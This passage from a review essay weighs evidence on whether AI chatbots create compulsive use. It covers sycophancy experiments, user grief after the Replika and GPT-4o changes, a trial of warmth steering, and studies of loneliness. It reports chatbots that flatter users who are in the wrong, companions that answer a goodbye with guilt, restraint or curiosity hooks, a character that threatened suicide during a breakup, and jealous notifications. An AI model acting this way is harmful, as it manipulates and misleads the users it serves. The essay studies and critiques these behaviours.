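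The table gives the estimated effect of supportive replies compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Willingness to return for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
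| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive one. Participants rated the supportive replies as better and trusted their source more. They trusted a reply more when the researchers said a human had written it, but the label did not change how much the reply influenced their judgement.

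Many participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", which may help explain why users continue to value its frequent approval. Suppose an adviser supports 95 per cent of people who are in the right and 51 per cent of people who are in the wrong. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident of being in the right should be only 65 per cent confident after getting the adviser's support. If the adviser supported everyone, that support would provide no information. Users would probably enjoy a chatbot's approval less if they discounted it in this way.

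The experiments compared constant support with constant criticism, and people preferred support, as almost any theory would predict. No group received support only some of the time, so the results cannot show whether reliable approval attracts people more than unpredictable approval. There was also no neutral adviser, so some of the effect may come from people's dislike of criticism. Participants reported their willingness to return on a questionnaire after one session, so the results don't show whether anyone came back or struggled to stay away.

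### Relief from loneliness, anxiety and doubt

A chatbot can also keep people coming back through negative reinforcement, by relieving a bad feeling. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who wrote that GPT-4o "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". Unlike praise, such relief can escape satiation because the need for it comes back. Someone who feels lonely every evening has a new reason to open the app each time, however good the last conversation was.

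Repeated reassurance seeking works in the same way. A person who fears having offended a colleague might ask a chatbot whether an email sounded rude. The chatbot says no and the worry fades, which makes asking again more likely. An hour later, the person thinks of another sentence that might have caused offence. Therapists see this cycle in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety, where the quick relief can keep people from learning that the doubt would have passed by itself. A chatbot will keep answering in the same patient tone long after a friend would have tired of the question.

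This kind of relief doesn't need to be unpredictable to act as a reward. Variation in the replies might still play a small part, since an answer that sounds less certain than the last could raise a new doubt. The evidence so far is mostly users' testimony, and researchers would need to record people's anxiety before and after each question to see how often any of this happens.

Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would replace them with two sisterly characters and avoid love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. ChatGPT was as available and reliable as before, so the romantic content of the reward seems to have mattered. But this was a single patient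 who was also seeing a psychiatrist, so other causes are possible.

### When Replika and GPT-4o changed

Companies have sometimes removed the reward suddenly, which allows a rough test of what users found rewarding. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company restored the feature for users who had signed up before February.

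De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the removal. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and negative posts from about 23 to 141. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still under one per cent of the total. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad because their Replika seemed to be gone altogether.

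These could be the complaints of disappointed customers, so De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing different things. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn a pet most (75), followed by their Replika (64), and to mourn a favourite app, car or brand less than either. But they did not expect losing Replika to disappoint them more than losing the app or car. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official online communities, where devoted users are probably overrepresented.

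OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had "cried all morning". Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people may write more dramatically when they are trying to change a company's mind.

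Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts under the same hashtag over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its replies, and 29 per cent users' rights. Many people were objecting to how OpenAI had treated them as well as to what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a judgement about lost abilities, but this reading leaves out the people who had built their work around the model.

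Users of other products also showed distress. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. They analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the cases. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these rises, including those in grief and suicidal expression, were larger when the company had removed or restricted features that supported the relationship. But unless users had lost access altogether, Do and colleagues included only cases with existing evidence that users had reacted badly, so their results probably overstate the effect of a typical update.

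### Grief or extinction

Extinction correctly predicts that users would notice the change at once, but there is less evidence for its prediction that they would soon stop trying. Posts with the #Keep4o hashtag peaked around the final retirement and then gradually declined, which resembles an extinction curve, but they measure protest rather than use of the chatbot. OpenAI had also rewarded the August protest by bringing the model back, which gave users a reason to persist the second time. A test of extinction would need data on how often people opened the app after the change, which none of these studies recorded.

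Grief better describes what people said they felt. Cheng found sycophancy in models from several companies, so someone who only wanted approval could have got it elsewhere. Yet only about 2 per cent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, many of whom tried to recreate the same companion on another service when the app closed in 2023. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that an update feels like a loss when it changes too many of the traits by which users recognise their companion.

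A simpler possible explanation for the GPT-4o protests is that users missed its greater warmth rather than one particular companion. They called its successors "cold" and "robotic", and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. But in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users of companion apps imagined an update that made their companion more capable but also able to love hundreds of other users at the same time. Participants agreed that the updated companion was technically better, yet their mourning averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 14 when nothing had changed. Nothing in the scenario made the companion less warm or less available, so the meaning of the relationship must have made the difference, at least in people's imagination.

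Extinction may still explain some of what users did next. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. After the Replika update, some users looked for ways around the new filter. If a workaround sometimes succeeded, the filter would have turned a steady reward into an intermittent one, giving those users good reason to keep trying.

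## Messages that delay leaving or prompt a return

The people who protested over Replika and GPT-4o wanted more from a chatbot than its company would give them. Other users want to cut back on their use, and some chatbots make that harder by messaging them when they try to stop or after they have left.

### What happens after a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the company a chance to act before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). At least one of these phrases appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The rate was about 12 per cent for both Flourish, a wellness app, and a companion built for an earlier experiment. It passed 50 per cent in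 some of the longest conversations, though longer conversations also have more chances to contain one of the phrases.

The team then tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged them by hand. They classed 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish, or 37 per cent, as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai.

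Flourish gave no such reply in 200 attempts, which shows that companion apps don't have to produce them. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. That may explain the difference, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so some replies that discourage leaving may come from a character's script rather than from a decision by the company.

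The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. In the most common (premature exit), the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon. It may also imply that leaving will hurt it (emotional neglect), demand an answer (emotional pressure), hint at something the user would miss (fear of missing out), or describe physically holding the user back (restraint). In the rarest, it ignores the goodbye. Some of these replies are quite mild, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?"

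The team tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on the tactics' drawbacks for the company.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit* | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
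|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

*The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

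All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The strongest was the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which led people to send over 14 times more messages. That amounted to between three and four extra messages and 82 extra seconds. The experimenters had also told people when to say goodbye, so they may not have been eager to leave. This is good evidence that a single line can delay an exit, but a delay of about a minute falls far short of compulsive use.

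Participants later rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use under any tactic. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "before you go" line. Anger was linked to more messages and words under every tactic but not to more time, which suggests short, irritated answers. The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the delay itself, because people reported their feelings after they had finished chatting.

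Politeness may also keep people in the conversation, although the questionnaire did not cover it. The team read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. About 43 per cent answered politely, 31 per cent continued out of curiosity and 15 per cent objected. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the curiosity line with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The line worked about equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a bond with the chatbot. Curiosity was about 68 points out of 100 with the line and 51 with the neutral farewell, while enjoyment was about 57 with either.

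The other tactics can drive customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined that they used the app. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much keener to stop using it, warn others about it and see the company held liable. The curiosity line had no significant effect on any of these. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That is slightly too strong, since participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, even though they didn't seem to hold it against the app.

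### A curiosity hook compared with a gamble

De Freitas and colleagues write that companion apps may not rely on "traditional mechanisms of addiction, such as dopamine-driven rewards". This is their interpretation, since their experiments did not measure dopamine or vary how often rewards came.

A line like "before you go" resembles an uncertain reward because the user doesn't know what is coming and can find out with one small action. The researchers attribute its effect to an information gap, the difference between what people know and what they want to know. But the line is more like a cliffhanger at the end of a television episode than a slot machine. Most presses of a slot machine's button win nothing, whereas a reply to the chatbot's line nearly always brings the promised message, and only the message's value is uncertain. Once the message arrives, the gap closes, and the user has no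 reason to stay unless the chatbot opens another.

Repetition could make the hook more like a gamble. If a companion ended every evening with "one more thing", and each time there was a one-in-five chance that the user would really enjoy it, staying would be rewarded on a random-ratio schedule. If what followed were always dull, the hook should weaken through extinction. The experiments cannot show what happens over weeks, because each participant saw the hook only once.

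### Breaking up and deleting an account

Some chatbots also plead with users who want to leave for good. When Rauh and colleagues told their five companions that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion answered, "Wait, please don't go!" Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away. The researchers tried this only once per app, so another attempt might have produced different replies.

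Such pleas can backfire. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. When one woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. The threat may have been part of the role-play, since the character's creator had modelled it on a mentally ill character from a book, but it left her scared to try another such relationship. By contrast, a Replika companion's farewell made its user wonder whether she should keep the app after all.

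According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Character.AI makes a similar appeal when people start to delete their accounts. It warns them that they will lose their chats and posts, along with "the love that we shared". A warning about permanent deletion is useful, but the mention of love adds no information about users' data. One user found the message manipulative and worried about its effect on children. The researchers did not measure how many people changed their minds.

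If the warning works, it works by making people fear a definite loss, not by offering an unpredictable reward. The streaks described earlier work in much the same way. People who want to quit can also use a streak to stay away from chatbots. One user woke from a dream believing that they had relapsed and broken a streak of days without them.

### Questions that keep a conversation going

A chatbot can also encourage people to keep talking before they think of saying goodbye. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do more, such as suggesting further ways to cook potatoes. The paper drew partly on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. The companions in Chen and Hiniker's interviews ended nearly every exchange with a question. When one man told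 his Grok companion that talking had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling.

These questions are predictable, so they do not fit the slot-machine account. They may keep people chatting by saving them the effort of thinking what to write next, and by making the end of a task a less clear place to stop. Some are also useful, such as when the chatbot needs more information. Neither team measured how much longer the questions made people stay.

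Hiniker and colleagues describe what they call relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that serve the product rather than the user by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. Their examples include asking endless questions, asking the user for care, and starting arguments.

They also predict that companies will learn to make companions give affection on a variable schedule, which would make them much more like slot machines. They do not report any company doing this on purpose. In the closest case, Chen and Hiniker interviewed a user of the app BIMOBIMO whose virtual boyfriend blocked her during arguments until she won him back. His affection was intermittent, but one user's account is not enough to tell whether that made her more attached to him.

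### Messages to people who are away

All five apps that Rauh's team examined encouraged regular visits, either through notifications or characters that expressed worry after an absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on. When one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees visited her boyfriend's city, her Character.AI companion sent her messages asking why she was with a person instead.

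Large technology companies have tried milder versions. Training guidelines for a Meta project said that unprompted messages would "help to improve re-engagement and user retention", according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. Meta confirmed the test. According to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, a chatbot could write first only within 14 days of a conversation that the user had started, and only if the user had asked it at least five questions. If the user didn't reply, it would send no more messages.

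Unprompted action has since become a selling point for assistants. Proton's *What is proactive AI* (2026) describes Meta's assistant Muse as acting without a prompt. Hutchinson's *Google tests proactive AI guidance app* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Google was testing an app that makes suggestions using information from a person's other Google apps. Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) noted in late October that Muse still topped the App Store six weeks after its launch, but that most people had no idea what to do with such assistants. Muse's popularity doesn't show that unprompted messages bring people back. An unprompted warning about a delayed flight may even save someone from checking repeatedly.

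Companies change these features often, so the next table gives the date of the evidence for each.

| Feature | Where researchers or reporters found it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies to a goodbye | PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai | De Freitas and colleagues, 2025 |
| Pleas or questions when a user plans to delete the app | Nomi, Replika, Linky | Rauh and colleagues, tested November 2025 |
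| Account-deletion warning that mentions love | Character.AI | *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, published January 2026 |
| Offers and questions at the end of replies | ChatGPT, Claude | Hiniker and colleagues, published June 2026 |
| Jealous notifications | Character.AI | Chen and Hiniker, published September 2026 |
| Action without a prompt | Muse | Proton, October 2026 |

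### When longer use pays

Advertising gives a company the clearest reason to prolong use, because it can show more adverts when people stay longer or visit more often. HiWaifu, for instance, showed a full-screen video every time Rauh's team opened a chat. Companies can also use conversations to help sell adverts elsewhere. Fortune (2025) described a change at Meta as the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its main advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said that its assistant would eventually earn money through adverts or subscriptions.

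Companies that sell in-app purchases benefit from longer use less directly, because it gives people more occasions to buy. The BIMOBIMO user, for instance, said that arguments quickly used up her free messages and she then had to pay to continue.

A company that charges a flat subscription gains when a user renews, but not from each extra hour of conversation. If a user pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent to produce, the company keeps $18 from someone who sends 200 messages and nothing from someone who sends 2,000. The company may still encourage frequent use if it believes that frequent users are more likely to renew, or that free users who reach a limit will upgrade.

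The audit of goodbyes gives only weak support to the idea that adverts make apps more manipulative. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which carried adverts, together gave manipulative replies to 43 per cent of goodbyes, compared with 29 per cent for Replika and Character.AI. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five, and five apps are too few to establish whether adverts make a difference.

A profit motive also doesn't prove that anyone planned the messages. In an interview published by Harvard University (2025), a researcher said that companies might not know about the specific manipulative techniques their apps use. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. There is less uncertainty about Character.AI's deletion warning, which is part of the app's interface, and Meta's guidelines, which named retention as a goal.

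## What trials and follow-up studies show

The experiments on goodbyes lasted a single conversation. Testing whether chatbots create lasting habits requires following people for weeks or months. Some researchers have run trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. Others have surveyed existing users and followed up later, which captures real habits but makes causes much harder to identify.

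### A trial that varied warmth by dose

Kirk and colleagues, mostly based at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the largest of these trials, with 3,534 British adults, between April and June 2025. In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. A third of the people in the main study had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

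Kirk's team wanted to vary how far a chatbot tried to build a bond with its user, which they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model shows a personality, jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have experiences of its own and gradually confides in the user. The team changed the model's internal workings instead of instructing it to behave this way, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions.

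As a language model reads text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, the steering vector v, which pushes the activations towards warmer replies. They added it at one layer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta:

new activations = old activations + λv

At a dose (λ) of 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it more formal and distant. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point warmth scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on instructions.

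The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy, with a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. People clearly noticed the memory, but it didn't make them like the chatbot more or feel sadder when the conversations ended. This counts against the idea that users come back mainly for moments when a character recalls something they said, at least over four weeks.

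### Liked less and missed more

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm models (the two positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Only about half of that change came from people tiring of the warm models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session. People found the warm and cold models equally helpful.

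Separation distress, the sadness people feel when contact ends, moved in the opposite direction. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On average, agreement was 6 points higher for warm models than for cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all the models. The rise was roughly 0.9 points a week faster for the warm ones, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

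Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The approaching loss may have revealed an attachment that had been growing all month. People may also be sadder when anything ends than when it stops for a weekend, and this was the end of a paid study that 93 per cent of participants said they had enjoyed.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a gap opening between wanting and liking. Sadness at parting measures wanting only indirectly, so they also asked people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. People who had used warm models gave ratings about 6 points higher out of 100. A single session with a warm model had no such effect a month later.

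The other measure was whether participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. At the end of the study, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44 per cent did it. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had met the chatbot only once. But warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, partly because people who had used the coldest model also said goodbye fairly often. Much of this might be politeness towards a chatbot they had used for a month.

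### One extra case in 23

The researchers also classified each participant by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0 per cent who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. The main classification uses only the direction of each change, so this group can include someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point. The figure is therefore not the share of users who became dependent.

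The combination was also less common than expected by chance. Liking fell for about 41 per cent of participants and sadness rose for about 68 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent of participants would have shown both. In this sample, then, wanting and liking mostly moved together.

The comparison between groups is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to models. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. Between people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model and people who debated policy with a cold one, the difference was about 9 points, or one additional case for every 11 people.

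Those figures depend on the comparison with deliberately cold models. Few people use a chatbot that avoids all friendliness, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a warm companion might change the risk less.

### Moderate warmth had the largest effect

People found a dose of 0.5 the most engaging, and it produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. The warmest model, at a dose of 1, scored lower on all three. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off, much as a robot that looks almost human can. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.3, not far from the most effective dose.

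This result fits poorly with the theory that people return mainly for approval. Steering a model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, and its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. If more agreement always made a model more attractive, the warmest model should have attracted people most. But warmth, agreement and simulated emotion all increased together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. People may have welcomed the agreement and disliked the emotion.

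The fading appeal of warm models fits satiation with a reliable reward, and the growing sadness fits attachment. Neither finding is evidence for unpredictable reward, because each participant's dose stayed the same throughout and the researchers did not try to make some models more consistent than others.

A month of talking to a warm model did not improve psychosocial health. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after, and combined the answers into two scores. Users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and neither difference was significant. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

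Whatever the model's warmth, conversations about emotional matters increased reliance on the chatbot more than policy debates did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They also left people with slightly worse emotional health than the debates did (by 0.06 standard deviations). Part of the difference in reliance may come from the questions used to measure it. One asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and another whether they had used its information or advice. Both come up more naturally after talking about a relationship than about tax policy.

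Kirk and colleagues do not claim that anyone in the trial became clinically addicted. They point out that severe dependency means pursuing something despite harm, and that their result might be better described as time spent on something that brings no lasting benefit. The trial could not have detected compulsive use, because participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for a few minutes a day.

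### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In another four-week trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of the trial.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to type to a chatbot, speak to one with a neutral voice or speak to one with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they wanted. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. In the revised version of their paper, they report that none of these differences significantly affected the outcomes they measured, which included loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The engaging voice therefore didn't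 clearly make people more dependent than text did, though a small effect could go undetected in groups of this size.

People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. This is the finding most often quoted from the trial, but it is a correlation, because the trial did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot.

The link could arise even if the chatbot affected nobody. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants are lonely before the trial begins, and that half of them choose to chat for more than 15 minutes a day, compared with one in eight of the others. The heavy users then consist of 100 lonely people and 100 others, so 50 per cent of them are lonely. The light users consist of 100 lonely people and 700 others, so 12.5 per cent of them are lonely. Heavy users are therefore four times as likely to be lonely as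 light users.

Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring loneliness at the start and adjusting for it, but they can't remove it, because people's lives change during a study. Someone who loses a job in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and feel worse by the fourth. To measure the effect of heavy use itself, a trial would have to assign the amount of use, as Allcott and colleagues did when they paid people to cut back on social media.

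The links with heavy use were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They add that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the slight drops in loneliness and socialising among participants as a whole.

As with social media, a small average effect can conceal strong reactions in a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial alongside an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A trial of about a thousand volunteers may include very few such users.

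### A companion chatbot against word games

Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, asked whether people keep using a companion chatbot once nobody pays them to, which the larger trials had not examined. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword) for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof.

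Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 people (22 per cent) said they had continued to use the chatbot. In the word-game group, 40 (62 per cent) said they had continued to play. Six people were still using Replika at the time of the survey, and 26 were still playing the games. The sample is small, but the gap between 22 and 62 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. With the usual margin of error, the gap is between about 25 and 55 percentage points.

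Both products advertised subscriptions, had game-like features and rewarded regular use, so those features alone are unlikely to explain the gap. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) says the result complicates the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. The result is also evidence against the idea that a few weeks with an attentive chatbot will hook most people.

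This finding is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion. Participants did not choose Replika, and many probably had no particular need for it, whereas word games appeal to a very wide audience. Continued use is different from compulsive use. Someone who solves one Wordle puzzle every day has a habit but no obvious problem. The six participants who kept using Replika could have included someone who badly wanted to stop, and the survey would not have identified that person.

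The result also bears on the comparison with gambling, because it fits the theory of unpredictable reward slightly better than the theory of reliable approval. More people went back to the word games, where they could not be sure of solving the day's puzzle, than to Replika, which is almost always friendly. But word games also involve skill, give a clear sense of achievement and finish within minutes, and any of these could have brought people back.

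People using Replika and people playing word games ended with similar levels of loneliness and social health. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company or support (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the third week. Talking to Replika may have made people want more contact, or it may only have reminded them to think about it.

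Guingrich and Graziano also describe two earlier studies with mixed results. In one, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to a general-purpose or companion chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 carried on as normal. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In the other study, 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and their interest in it declined. They may have tired of Mitsuku because its conversation was poor, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

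### How distress and heavy use can feed each other

As with social media, heavy chatbot use could make people unhappy, or unhappy people could use chatbots more. Mistaking distress that came first for a result of chatbot use is called reverse causation, and a survey that questions people only once cannot detect it. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. The headline gives one possible explanation, but the same finding would appear if unhappy people turned to companions more.

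Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or social chatbot use tends to come first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Between 26 and 30 per cent used chatbots socially at any one time, for example to get advice on life decisions or for company.

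People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who had increased their social use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence for the reverse, which comes from a single question about emotional isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

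Even if both effects are real, they need not produce a spiral. Let L be how far a person's loneliness is above its usual level and C how far their chatbot use is above its usual level. Suppose that half of each carries over to the next survey, and that each adds a tenth of itself to the other:

next L = 0.5L + 0.1C

next C = 0.5C + 0.1L

These numbers are invented for illustration. If a bad month raises loneliness (L) from 0 to 1, it will be 0.5 at the next survey and 0.26 at the one after. Without any effect of chatbot use, the last figure would be 0.25, so the feedback between loneliness and use adds only 0.01. For loneliness and use to keep increasing each other, the two effects set at 0.1 would have to be greater than 0.5. In Folk and Dunn's study, average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year. This makes a runaway spiral unlikely for most people, but a minority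 could still experience one.

If loneliness does lead people to use chatbots, that fits the negative reinforcement described earlier. The link from chatbot use to loneliness is harder to interpret. Chatbots may replace better company, or people who are already growing lonelier may use them more.

### A year with Character.AI

Between September 2024 and September 2025, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Living with AI Companions*) surveyed 1,182 Americans who were already committed users of Character.AI. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using it.

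People who had made the chatbot a bigger part of their daily lives at the start tended to still have it as a bigger part a year later. They also confided in it more, used it more for companionship and were more likely to have kept using it. Using it mainly for companionship at the start did not make people more likely to continue. These results fit habit somewhat better than attachment, although heavy users of an app may also be the ones who like it most.

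Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, only an indirect one through continued use. Zhang and colleagues also found that heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

The size of such an indirect link is the product of its two steps. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. The product is a reduction in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to just above the 49th.

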